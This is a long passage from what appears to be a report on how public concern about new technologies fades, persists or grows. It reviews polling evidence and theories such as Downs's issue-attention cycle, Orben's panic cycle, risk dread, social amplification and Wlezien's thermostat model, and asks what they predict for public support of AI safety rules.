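# How public concern about new technologies fades, lasts or grows, and what that predicts for AI risk

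## The claim that fears of new technology fade, and how concern is measured

Public concern about a technology is the share of people who tell pollsters that it worries them or will do harm. People have worried about nuclear reactors and genetically modified food, and in the 2020s many worry about artificial intelligence (AI). Normalization is the process by which a technology comes to seem ordinary and stops worrying the public. Many commentators believe that nearly every feared technology eventually goes through this process, and they expect AI to do the same.

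The belief matters for policy because governments are deciding whether to adopt AI safety measures, which are rules to reduce serious harm from AI, such as required testing, outside inspection, licensing or a slowdown. A politician who thinks that alarm about AI will pass in a few years has a reason to wait it out rather than act on it.

### The popular claim and the reply

Railways, test-tube babies and gene splicing are the stock examples of fears that faded. England opened the world's first public railway in 1825. As trains spread across Europe, some people feared a "railway sickness" caused by the shaking of the carriages and speeds of up to 30 kilometres an hour, according to Onusseit's *Demonized inventions* (2023). "Test-tube baby" was the newspapers' name for a child conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body and place the embryo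 in a womb. Discover's *Technology that brought down civilization* recalls that in 1974 the biologist James Watson warned a committee of the US Congress that "all hell will break loose" if embryo transplants succeeded. Gene splicing, the joining of DNA from different organisms, alarmed some of the biologists who worked on it in the 1970s. Today people ride trains, visit IVF clinics and inject insulin made by gene-spliced bacteria without much thought.

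*Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) gives the fullest statement of the claim. It describes a "Tech Panic Cycle" with four stages. At first, few people know about the technology and fear is low. Then campaigners raise the alarm, threatened industries and politicians take it up, and journalists amplify it until fear peaks. In the third stage, people use the technology, see its benefits and become less afraid. Finally, the public moves on while the campaigners look for something newer. Grady and Castro trace this cycle through printed books, recorded sound and motion pictures. They place generative AI (systems that produce text, images and music) in the stage where fear is rising, and conclude that legislators should put off any rules aimed at it until the panic subsides.

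Newspaper columnists make the same argument more loosely. Michael McKenna, in The Washington Times (2026), lists railways, electricity, vaccines, television and a dozen other innovations. He thinks they all drew worries like those about AI and then improved life for everyone. Boran (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, predicts that in 30 years someone will write a column about the great AI panic of the 2020s. But she concedes that, unlike in the past, the loudest alarms now come from the people who build the technology.

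Much of the evidence for the cycle is weaker than confident accounts of it suggest. Grady and Castro document past fear mostly with headlines and quotations from abbots, composers and union leaders, which show that some people were alarmed but not how many. Their history of recorded sound includes a 1942 opinion poll in which 73% of Americans wanted legal action against the musicians' union for banning its members from making recordings. But that poll measured anger at the union, which had little to do with whether people had once feared the phonograph. The union later gave up its ban in return for royalties, so some of the musicians' worry may have faded because the deal addressed it.

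Another weakness is that believers in the pattern can treat any lasting opposition as fear that has not faded yet, so no amount of it could count against the pattern. Ronald Bailey, in Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*, calls the pattern the "yuck-to-yippee arc" and takes IVF as his model. He acknowledges that people still object to human cloning and genetic enhancement, but predicts that most will accept cloning when the first healthy clone is born, and says that on enhancement the public is "still in the yuck phase". Boran's forecast, though full of jokes, can be tested because it gives a date.

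Some opposition to new technologies has not faded. Scientific American's *What Worries People about Future Science and Tech Innovations?*, an article on surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, discusses the idea that resistance fades as people become familiar with a technology. It reports that acceptance of IVF grew as people got to know it, while resistance to cloning persisted. In Germany, concern about nuclear power grew. According to Onusseit, Germans in the 1960s saw atomic energy as a cheap and clean alternative to coal and oil. Protesters occupied a planned reactor site at Wyhl in 1975, and accidents abroad spread the worry further. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the government decided to give up nuclear power, which had by then supplied German homes for half a century.

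Concern about a new technology can fade, last or harden. It fades when fewer people worry as the technology becomes familiar, as the popular claim predicts for AI. It lasts when the share of worried people stays roughly the same, as Scientific American reports for cloning. It hardens when, after the technology has arrived, more people worry or the worried become more firmly opposed. Because anyone can find a few cases of each, a list of examples proves little, and the cases used for forecasting will need to be chosen with care.

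### Concern, salience and support for rules

People who talk of the public "getting over" a technology conflate three things that pollsters measure with different questions. Concern is the share of people who worry about the technology or expect harm from it. Salience is how important people consider the issue compared with others. Support for rules is the share who want the technology restricted, tested or regulated, whether or not it worries them.

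An example shows how they can diverge. Suppose delivery drones have just appeared in a country with 1,000 adults, and a pollster questions all of them in the first year and again in the sixth.

| | Year 1 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Drones worry them (concern) | 600 | 450 |
| Name drones as the country's main problem (salience) | 100 | 20 |
| Want licences for drone operators (support for rules) | 500 | 690 |
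| Worried people who want licences | 420 of 600 | 360 of 450 |
| Unworried people who want licences | 80 of 400 | 330 of 550 |

Concern has fallen by a quarter because people have watched thousands of parcels land safely. Salience has collapsed because a recession began in the fifth year, and people asked to name the country's main problem now say "jobs". Salience would have fallen even if all 1,000 people were still nervous about drones. Support for rules has gone up, mostly among people who aren't worried at all. They now see a drone licence like a driving licence, as something any sensible country has.

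A journalist who saw only the first row would report that the public had got used to drones, while a legislator who saw only the third would think the case for a licensing law had never been stronger. The legislator might then be surprised by how few voters cared when the bill failed.

Real surveys show similar gaps. In 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reported that 42% of Americans expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next decade, while 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate it. So at least 23% of adults wanted more regulation without expecting a negative effect overall. Even among those who expected a very positive effect, 43% thought the government had done too little, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. They are like the people in the last row of the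 table, who want drone operators licensed although drones do not worry them.

The standard question for measuring salience comes from the polling company Gallup (2026), which asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets people answer in their own words. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* reports that in September 2026, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living, and only 1% the advancement of computers and technology, the category nearest to AI. This is a demanding measure, since an issue can matter a good deal to people without being the first they think of. The environment, pollution and climate change together also got only 1%, for example. But the question is a fair guide to what people bring up unprompted, and widespread concern about AI hardly showed up in the answers.

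### Samples, and the difference between a repeated poll and a panel survey

Pollsters question a sample to estimate what a whole population thinks, so every figure has some random error. For a simple random sample, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people in the sample. With 1,000 people and an answer near 50%, this is about 3 percentage points either way. If a pollster drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 would give a figure within 3 points of the true one.

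The margin of error for a change between two polls of 1,000 people is about 4.4 points, larger than for either poll alone, because both polls carry error. A fall in concern from 52% to 49% could therefore easily be chance. The margin is also larger for small groups within a poll. If 150 of the 1,000 people are under 30, the figure for young adults is accurate only to within about 8 points. Pollsters also give some respondents more weight than others to make the sample match the population, which widens the margin a little further.

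A poll's margin of error does not include error from a badly chosen sample. Polls that use panels anyone can join online can be badly wrong. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, gives an extreme example. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

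A repeated poll asks the same question of a fresh sample at different dates, so it shows change in the public as a whole. Gallup and Bentley University have repeatedly asked Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40% answered "more harm" in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Concern had returned almost to its 2023 level, although the first two polls alone would have suggested that it was fading. Over the last two years of that period, the share of people who called themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70%.

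A repeated poll cannot show which people changed their minds. The rise of eight points between 2025 and 2026 could equally mean that 8% of adults turned against AI and nobody warmed to it, or that 20% turned against it while 12% went the other way. Only a panel survey, which questions the same people again, can tell these apart. The membership of age groups also changes between polls. Among adults aged 18 to 29, the "more harm" answer rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, but by 2026 the oldest of the 2023 group had left it and people who had been 15 had joined. Over decades this effect becomes large. Concern can fade without anyone changing their mind if worried older people die and people who grew up with the technology take their place.

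Panel surveys have drawbacks too. Some people drop out, often the less interested ones, and being asked about AI every year may make the rest pay more attention to it than other people do. The name also causes confusion, because Gallup and Pew both draw many of their samples from large standing panels. A poll of this kind is a panel survey only if the researchers question the same people again and compare their answers.

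Some evidence for the popular claim comes from a third kind of study, which compares different people at one time. Pew found that people who had heard more about driverless cars were more enthusiastic about them, and Scientific American rightly adds that the link may not persist over time. Learning about driverless cars may make people like them, or people who already like gadgets may read more about them.

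### How the wording changes the answer

Over about three months in 2026, three American pollsters asked people for their overall opinion of AI. Roser compared the results of these three polls and two other surveys.

| Pollster | Choice offered | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
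| Quinnipiac | More harm or more good | 55% | – | 34% |

Gallup found that 9% of Americans thought well of AI, while Quinnipiac University found that 34% did. Most of the gap probably comes from the middle answer. Gallup let people say that AI does equal harm and good, and half of them said so. Quinnipiac reported no such middle group, so people with mixed feelings had to choose a side, and many chose "good". Quinnipiac also polled by telephone while Gallup used a web survey, which may account for part of the difference.

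Pew also asks a different kind of question, about how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel rather than how they judge its consequences. Someone may be more concerned than excited about AI and still expect it to do more good than harm, just as a patient may be worried about surgery and still expect it to help.

Answers also depend on what the question asks about. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 40% of respondents expected AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative, while 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. In the polling firm Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), 35% called AI a good thing, while 18% said it was having a positive impact on the world.

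Polls are still useful despite these problems. In all five surveys that Roser compared, negative views outnumbered positive ones. Wording causes the most trouble when someone compares polls from two dates, because a change in the question can be mistaken for a change in public opinion. Even Pew's long-running question has changed slightly. In 2021 it described "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they do, while later versions say only "artificial intelligence (AI)". Concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. The new wording could explain some of that change, but a change that large is unlikely to come from wording alone.

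### Why one late poll cannot show that fear fell

The claim that fear of IVF faded often rests on a poll from August 1978, a month after the first IVF birth, in which 60% of Americans favoured the procedure. One poll can't show whether opinion changed. Approval might have risen from 30% when people saw a healthy baby, stayed at 60% for years, or fallen from 70%. Showing that fear fell requires an earlier poll that asked the same question. For most technologies there isn't one, because pollsters tend to start asking when a technology makes the news.

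Writers fill this gap by comparing answers to different poll questions. Reason magazine compares the 1978 approval figure with a 1969 poll in which a majority thought that making test-tube babies was "against God's will". Patricia Stapleton, writing in The Conversation, compares the 28% who opposed IVF as "not natural" in 1978 with the 12% who called it morally wrong in 2013. Quotations from famous people are even weaker evidence of public opinion. Stapleton also writes that hostile coverage and protests by anti-abortion groups misrepresented what most Americans thought of IVF at the time. If so, part of the fear that later "faded" was never widespread.

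The record is better for AI, because Pew was already asking about it in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. But that record is still short, and a trend in concern would not by itself show whether the concern was sensible. Train passengers who kept arriving in good health were evidence against railway sickness, because a real sickness would have shown up in them. It is reasonable for concern to fade after evidence like this. But concern in polls can also fall because people get bored with the subject, even if they have learned nothing about the danger.

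Two questions remain that evidence from past technologies can help answer. Will public support for AI safety measures last as AI becomes familiar? And under what conditions are people right to stop worrying about a technology?

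## Theories of why concern fades, lasts or grows

Several theories explain what happens to public worry after a danger becomes widely known. They conflict less often than they seem to, because some explain concern and others explain salience or support for rules.

### Why attention fades before anyone solves the problem

The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of fading. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public attention to most of America's domestic problems goes through an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages:

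1. **Pre-problem.** The harm exists, and is often at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events, such as the riots in American cities between 1965 and 1967, wake the public up. People are frightened, but also confident that the country can fix the problem quickly.
3. **Realizing the cost.** People learn that a solution would be expensive and would take something away from millions of others. Cars cause smog, for example, and drivers want to keep driving.
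4. **Decline of interest.** Some people get discouraged, some push the subject out of their minds because it feels threatening, and some get bored. Meanwhile another issue reaches the second stage and draws attention away.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes that the government created during the alarm usually carry on.

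Downs's theory is about salience, or how much attention people pay to a problem. People in the fourth stage may still think smog is harmful but no longer want to hear about it. Downs stressed that the problem is usually "largely unresolved" when attention fades, so the decline doesn't mean the danger has shrunk.

Downs expected this cycle only when a problem meets three conditions. A minority suffers much more from it than most people do, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not, or is no longer, exciting to watch. Inflation fails the first condition because everyone pays higher prices, and economic worries keep appearing in answers to Gallup's question about the country's main problem. His theory would be weaker if a problem that met all three conditions held the public's attention for decades, or if attention usually faded only after the problem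 had shrunk.

Downs relied on his own observation of American politics. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for the cycle in government records instead. It listed 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak, and the peaks came at different times. Welfare, for instance, had 7 changes in the 1950s, 35 in the 1960s and 25 between 1970 and mid-1982.

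A peak alone is weak evidence for a cycle, since any series that goes up and down has a highest decade. The level of activity after the peak is more informative. In five areas, including welfare and defence, government activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Housing was an exception, with about as many changes per decade after its peak in the 1940s as before. Peters and Hogwood also found that government was most active when public interest in an issue peaked or just afterwards. If new technologies follow the same pattern, politicians will make many of the rules during a short period of high attention, and the agencies they create will keep working after the public has lost interest.

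### Why worry moves to a newer technology

Downs wrote about harms that people were already suffering, such as poverty and smog, but the harms of a new technology are often still a guess. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes how worry about such harms starts and stops. The title refers to Sisyphus, who in Greek myth had to push a boulder up a hill forever because it rolled back down each time he reached the top.

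Orben's opening example is radio. Americans owned 6,000 sets in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston, who had studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16, concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Orben remarks that many parents today would be delighted if their children listened to a radio play instead of using their phones.

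Orben's cycle has four stages. In the first, people come to see a new technology as an unstoppable force that affects all its users alike, and they link it to a problem already in the news, such as youth violence. In the second, politicians take up the worry, which wins them headlines, and ask scientists to study it. In the third, the scientists start almost from nothing because they have no general theory that carries over from the last technology. They begin with crude questions, such as whether television makes children violent, and only later ask which programmes affect which children. In the fourth, a newer technology becomes popular before the scientists have useful answers, and people start to worry about that instead.

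Concern about comic books followed a similar pattern. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham wrote that comic books contributed to many children's maladjustment, and his work helped bring about laws restricting them. But adolescent aggression continued, and people have since blamed it on video games and song lyrics.

Orben's most important claim for forecasting is that evidence does not end these worries. In her account, people stopped fearing radio because they began to fear newer media instead, and no one had to refute Preston first. If she is right, a fear's fading is poor evidence that it was mistaken.

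Orben's cycle closely resembles the one Grady and Castro describe, but she draws a different lesson from it. They want legislators to wait until the panic subsides. Following the technology scholar David Collingridge, she argues that a society that waits for conclusive evidence may find the technology too entrenched to change. She thinks restricting a technology until its makers prove it harmless would go too far, and prefers early decisions that researchers monitor and governments correct.

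The theory would be less plausible if concern often fell soon after reassuring studies appeared, or if it stayed high long after people had found something newer to worry about. Orben relies on the writings of doctors, politicians and researchers rather than polls, so it is unclear how many ordinary parents ever worried about radio. Her cases are also nearly all entertainment for children, and the worst that critics feared from a radio serial was much milder than a reactor accident or an engineered plague.

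### Why some dangers keep worrying people

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues wanted to know why people fear some hazards much more than others. In a 1978 study led by Baruch Fischhoff, they asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants also rated each one on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily. These ratings were so closely correlated that the researchers could reduce them to two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity.

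A hazard scores high on dread if people see it as uncontrollable, deadly, unfair, potentially catastrophic or a threat to future generations. It scores high on unfamiliarity if they see it as new and poorly understood, impossible to observe, or slow to cause harm. People think a hazard is riskier the more they dread it or the less familiar it seems, according to *Are Non-Native Plants Perceived to Be More Risky?*, a study of horticulturists that draws on this research. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a food-safety report, adds a third dimension, the number of people exposed.

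Everyday use should mainly make a technology less unfamiliar. When microwave ovens were new, people could not see the radiation or judge what it did to their food, but after a few hundred meals the oven seemed ordinary. Use gives people much less evidence about how likely a rare catastrophe is or how bad it would be. So concern should fade with use when people fear a technology because it is strange, but fall only partway and then level off when they fear it because it might kill thousands.

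This theory would be weakened if daily use alone reduced concern about a dreaded technology to the level of concern about ordinary appliances, while the catastrophe remained possible. That could happen, because the study of horticulturists suggests that familiar hazards may arouse fewer negative feelings. If so, dread might also wear off. Psychologists have run experiments on this kind of habituation.

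The 1978 study can't settle the matter, because it compared 30 hazards at one date instead of following them over time. It also averaged participants' ratings, so a middling score could mean that everyone was a little worried, or that half the participants were terrified and the other half unmoved. Still, participants generally judged current levels of risk to be unacceptably high, which suggests that people can live with a familiar hazard for years and still want it to be safer.

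### How news and group loyalty can make concern grow

People learn about most technological dangers from other people, who may exaggerate or play down the danger. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) compares scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends to a series of stations that relay a radio signal. They each pick out some of the information, interpret it, attach values to it and pass on a stronger or weaker version. People then act on what they have heard, and their actions become news in turn.

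In one of their examples, Switzerland found bacteria in its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, recalled 200 tons of it and ordered it incinerated. Rival cheesemakers in France were pleased at first, but they lost business too when people around the world cut their consumption of the cheese by more than 25%, regardless of who had made it.

How people react to an accident depends partly on what they think it means for the future. Kasperson and colleagues point out that a train crash with many deaths may cause little wider alarm, because people think they understand trains. But a small accident in a nuclear reactor or a gene-splicing laboratory can cause a great deal, because people take it as a sign that nobody is in control and that worse will follow. So a focusing event (an accident, attack or discovery that suddenly draws attention to a risk) need not be large.

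Concern can also grow without any accident. Heavy coverage may increase worry even when it is balanced, because it keeps reminding people of the danger and because reassuring claims may not cancel out frightening ones. When experts argue in public, people may conclude that none of them understands the risk. But concern can also stay low when the dangers are well documented. In the 1980s, for example, Americans took little interest in radon, a radioactive gas that can build up inside houses.

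Some of this has experimental support. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues, who passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain of people and found that the risk it described grew as people retold it. The larger framework is harder to test, because a believer can say that the stations amplified concern if it rises and weakened it if it falls. Kasperson and colleagues called their framework "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict public reactions. To test it fairly, a researcher would have to measure the coverage and the disputes first, then predict concern from them. The framework would fail if concern followed the number of injuries regardless of news coverage.

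Friends and political allies have an especially strong influence on how people see a risk. Kasperson and colleagues argue that once a risk becomes an issue between social groups, people interpret later news according to the side they have taken, and contrary information may not change their minds. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and others developed a similar idea into the theory of cultural cognition, which holds that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of their groups. The theory grew out of the anthropologist Mary Douglas's work on risk and blame. *Cultural Theory and Risk*, a review of that tradition, credits it with explaining why people tolerate some risks while others turn into disputes over blame and power.

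A man whose friends all oppose a planned waste incinerator could lose some of them by saying it is safe, while his opinion will have almost no effect on the town council's decision. So he has a reason to remember the alarming reports and look for flaws in the reassuring ones. A woman whose friends all want the jobs it would bring has a reason to do the opposite. If both read every report on the incinerator, they may end up disagreeing more than when they began.

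Where this happens, concern lasts because worry has become a sign of loyalty. Concern may harden while the national average stays level, if one side grows more worried and the other less. Cultural cognition would be a poor explanation if worry rose and fell together in opposing groups, or if good evidence regularly brought their views closer. The theory also gives no reason to expect a lasting divide over a technology on which no group has taken a side.

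### Why demand for new rules falls after government acts

People who remain worried may still stop asking for new rules once they have the ones they wanted. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien built a model of this effect. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compares the public to a device that calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when the room is warm enough. The formula is:

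R = P* − P

Here P* is the amount of policy the public prefers, P is the amount it currently has, and R is the public's relative preference, or how much more it wants (less, if R is negative). For P*, Wlezien uses the preference of the median person, who is in the middle when people are ranked by how much policy they want.

For example, suppose a score from 0 to 10 measures how strict the drone rules are in the imaginary country with delivery drones.

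| What happens | Preferred strictness (P*) | Current strictness (P) | Relative preference (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones appear and there are few rules | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| Parliament requires licences | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| A drone brings down a passenger plane | 9 | 5 | +4 |
| Parliament grounds every drone | 9 | 10 | −1 |

Between the first and second rows, demand for more rules falls from 4 to 1, although the public wants the same strictness as before. A poll that asked "Is the government doing too little about drones?" would show a steep fall in support for action, while one that asked "Should drone operators need a licence?" might show no change. Under the model, demand for action would also rise again if parliament scrapped the licences, even without a new accident.

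Wlezien tested the model on American federal spending from 1977 to 1991. An annual survey asked people whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on defence and other programmes. He calculated net support for more spending as the percentage who said "too little" minus the percentage who said "too much". Each 1% increase, after inflation, in the money Congress approved for defence reduced net support for more defence spending by about 2.7 points, other things being equal.

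The public's preferred level of defence spending also changed. When net dislike of the Soviet Union rose by 10 points, net support for more defence spending rose by about 6.6 points that year and another 6 the next. Even when that dislike did not change, net support tended to rise by about 11.5 points a year. Congress would therefore have had to increase defence funding by roughly 4.3% a year (11.5 ÷ 2.7) to keep net support from rising.

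The effect was much weaker for education, health, welfare, cities and the environment. A 1% increase in total funding for all five reduced net support by only 0.18 points, and people mostly did not react to the funding of individual programmes. Wlezien attributes the difference to the public hearing much more about the defence budget. His defence result comes from only 15 yearly observations, but the contrast makes sense, since people can't adjust to a policy they haven't heard of. A technical rule about product testing might therefore leave demand for action unchanged.

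The model may also apply only to some issues. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues think it describes issues that divide the political parties. On what they call issues of cultural shift, opinion moves over the long term as society's values change. If rules for a technology were such an issue, support for them could keep rising even as governments adopted more of them.

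The thermostat model is also open to criticism for treating the public as a single group. Wlezien defends this by citing Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, who found that different groups of Americans tend to change their opinions in the same direction at the same time. Cultural cognition theory predicts the opposite once views about a risk have become a sign of group identity. Even where groups do change their opinions together, the model would be wrong if demand for action stayed just as high after a major, well-publicized law, without any new reason for alarm.

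### Predictions for a technology in daily use

Suppose people use a technology every day, its makers keep changing it, and the worst case people fear has not happened. Daily use should make the technology more familiar, but each big change makes part of it unfamiliar again. The theories differ most on what happens when a newer technology arrives. Orben's cycle implies that people will then stop worrying about the old one, while the work on dread implies that many will keep worrying as long as they think a catastrophe is possible.

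The constant changes also make Orben's prediction less clear, because the newer thing might be the next version of the same technology. People might then shift their worry from last year's version to this year's, and a poll about the technology in general would show no fall in concern.

| Theory | What it explains | Prediction for this technology |
|---|---|---|
| Downs's issue-attention cycle | Salience | Falls as people realize what controlling the technology would cost them, with occasional revivals; agencies from the peak years survive |
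| Orben's cycle of technology panics | Concern | Falls when people find something newer to worry about, whether or not research has answered the old question; a striking new version may restart it |
| Dread and unfamiliarity | Concern | Falls part of the way with use, may rise after big changes, and stays above the level for ordinary technologies |
| Social amplification | Concern and salience | Rise and fall with news coverage and expert disputes; even a small accident may cause a jump |
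| Cultural cognition | Concern | Hardens into a lasting divide if political or social groups take sides |
| Wlezien's thermostatic model | Support for further rules | Stays high while government does little, falls after a well-known law, and rises again if the technology comes to seem more dangerous |

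## Experiments on how people get used to risks and changes

Polls rarely show why concern falls. Experiments can help, because researchers decide who receives certain information and compare those people with similar people who do not. Researchers cannot control who experiences a flood, but they can treat one as a natural experiment, in which an event affects some people and not others largely by chance.

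### Does learning about a technology reassure people?

In the 2000s, few Americans claimed to know much about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre. Those who did were much more likely than others to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Many commentators concluded that people would view nanotechnology more favourably as they heard more about it. Dan Kahan and colleagues call this the "familiarity hypothesis" in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

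They tested the familiarity hypothesis on 1,850 people, according to a summary that Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, published under the same title. Some participants received balanced information about the technology's risks and benefits, while others received none. The information divided the participants, as cultural cognition theory predicts, rather than making them more favourable overall, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts. According to a research brief from the Pew Charitable Trusts (2009), individualists who accepted social hierarchy were more likely to see the benefits as larger than the risks if they had received the information, while egalitarians who put the community first were more likely to see the risks as larger.

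The earlier polls had the same weakness as the survey on driverless cars, because people who already like technology tend to hear of new inventions first. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan says the polls "have been confusing cause with effect". Suppose a town has 100 enthusiasts and 100 sceptics, and 40 of the enthusiasts but only 10 of the sceptics have read about nanotechnology. A pollster would find that 80% of the readers approve of it (40 of 50), compared with 40% of everyone else (60 of 150), even though reading changed nobody's mind.

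The experiment also suggests that a technology can divide people when most of them have barely heard of it. But someone who has used a product for ten years without harm has evidence that reading about it could not provide. Kahan's result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that publicity calms people than against the idea that safe daily use does.

### How quickly the effect of a flood wears off

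Flood insurance purchases in the United States are an unusually good measure of how long people react to a danger. Homeowners decide every year whether to buy the insurance, and the federal government sets the price, which does not rise after a flood. Official maps also show how likely each property is to flood. So if more people buy insurance after a flood, the most likely reason is that they now think another flood is more probable.

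The economist Justin Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance purchases in 10,841 communities from 1990 to 2007. He compared each community's purchases with its own record in the year before a major flood, and adjusted for statewide changes. His method assumes that the year a flood strikes is random, given a community's geography. Purchases showed no trend before the flood, which supports that assumption.

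The number of flood insurance policies per person rose by a modest 8% in the year of the flood and peaked a year later at 9% above its pre-flood level. It then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect any effect.

The reaction fell by half in roughly four and a half years, assuming it declined in a straight line from its peak in the first year after the flood to zero in the tenth. This is probably a low estimate, because an effect too small to detect may have remained. Gallagher also thinks that the data from 1990 onwards understate the effect somewhat, because he could not account for people's reactions to earlier floods.

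The effect fades at different speeds in other data. Gallagher also examined whole counties from 1980 to 2007, where the effect took about 15 years to fade, according to the American Economic Association's *Will there be a spike in flood insurance take-up in 2016?* (2016). *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households* (Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2023) covers only places where insurance is voluntary and reports a faster decline. The last column of the table applies the same straight-line calculation to each.

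| Data | Increase a year after the flood | Effect gone | Time from peak until half was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallagher, communities, 1990–2007 | 9% | After 9 years | About 4.5 years |
| Gallagher, counties, 1980–2007 | 9% | After about 15 years | About 7 years |
| Choi and colleagues, voluntary insurance | 7% | After 5 years | About 2 years |

It might seem sensible to worry less after several dry years. But a dry decade tells a homeowner little if the town has 50 years of flood records. In its simplest form, the calculation for a homeowner who uses the whole record is:

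estimated yearly chance of a flood = S / t

Here S is the number of floods and t is the number of years on record. Gallagher's version adds two constants for what the homeowner believed at the start. If a town has had five floods in 50 years and the river floods again the next year, the estimate is 6/51, or 11.8%. If the river doesn't flood that year, the estimate is 5/51, or 9.8%. After ten more dry years, the two estimates fall to 6/61 and 5/61. The first is still a fifth higher than the second, so the extra flood should matter as much as it did at the start.

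Real homeowners behaved as if old floods counted for less. Gallagher matched their purchases better by multiplying each flood's weight by a number below 1, which he calls δ, once for each year that had passed. If the weight halves every 4.5 years, δ is about 0.86, and a flood from ten years ago counts about a fifth as much as one this year.

Forgetting is only one possible reason. People who lived through the flood may have moved away, and newcomers may never have heard of it. Gallagher's data cover communities, not individual households, so he could not tell which explanation was right. Purchases fell quickly in communities with growing populations but stayed fairly high in shrinking ones, which suggests newcomers matter. But the counties that attracted the most migrants did not react differently from the rest.

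Television also influenced who bought insurance. In places that stayed dry but received the same local television news as a flooded area, purchases rose about a third as much as in the flooded communities. Distance from the flood made no difference, and people reacted just as strongly when the flooded county had a very different flood history from their own. This fits the theory of social amplification, since people seem to have responded to the coverage without considering how relevant the flood was to them.

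In some places, though, the effect lasted. Ortega, in *Learning from experience*, compared homes inside an official flood zone with homes just outside it after a single large storm. The increase in insurance disappeared within three years inside the zone but was highly persistent outside it. Ortega's explanation is that people outside the zone had been flooded for the first time and learned their homes were at risk, while people inside it had only received a reminder. One storm is not much evidence for a general rule, but if the same is true of technology, an accident that reveals an unsuspected danger should affect people for longer than one that confirms what they already feared.

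People may also learn more easily from events that happen close together. In *Homeowners forget about past floods when assessing flood risk*, Gallagher (2014) contrasts his findings with a study by the economist Lucas Davis of a community with an unusual number of cancer cases. House prices there changed as they would if buyers had remembered every case, but all the cases occurred within three years.

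### When people stop remarking on unusual weather

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied how people get used to a harmful condition that, unlike a flood, persists for years. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts by people in the United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county each week. They compared each week's temperature with the county's average for the same week in the 1980s.

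The climate has changed more in some counties and seasons than in others, so the researchers could compare people facing an unusual temperature for the first time with people who had faced it for years. In cold seasons, people posted more about the weather when it was colder than the old average. But where the unusual cold had returned for more than five years in a row, the extra posts stopped. People got used to unusually hot, humid weather even faster, although that estimate is less precise. They seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier.

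Moore and colleagues then checked whether people had stopped mentioning the weather because it no longer bothered them. They used software to score the emotional tone of the words in posts that did not mention the weather. Unusual cold and humid heat made these posts more negative, and still did so after five to ten years. So people had stopped mentioning conditions that continued to lower their mood.

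The number of posts reflects how often people bring up the weather unprompted, so it is closer to a measure of salience than of concern. Moore and colleagues did not ask anyone whether the weather worried them, and people who post on Twitter are not a random sample of the public. Their evidence is also about discomfort, which is much milder than the harms people fear from the most dreaded technologies. Still, it is a clear case of attention falling even though the harm had not gone away.

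The researchers also applied their estimate to 21st-century climate projections under high emissions. The United States would become much hotter than its fixed 1981 to 2010 average, but a typical year would seem only slightly warm compared with the weather people had recently experienced, and about a quarter of years would seem cooler than normal. People might similarly fail to notice a technology gradually becoming more dangerous if they compared each new version only with the last few.

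### How attitudes shift when a change takes effect

People may also accept a change because they have to live with it. Psychologists use "rationalization" to mean judging an unwelcome situation to be better than it is. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Kristin Laurin tested whether people do this more once an expected change takes effect.

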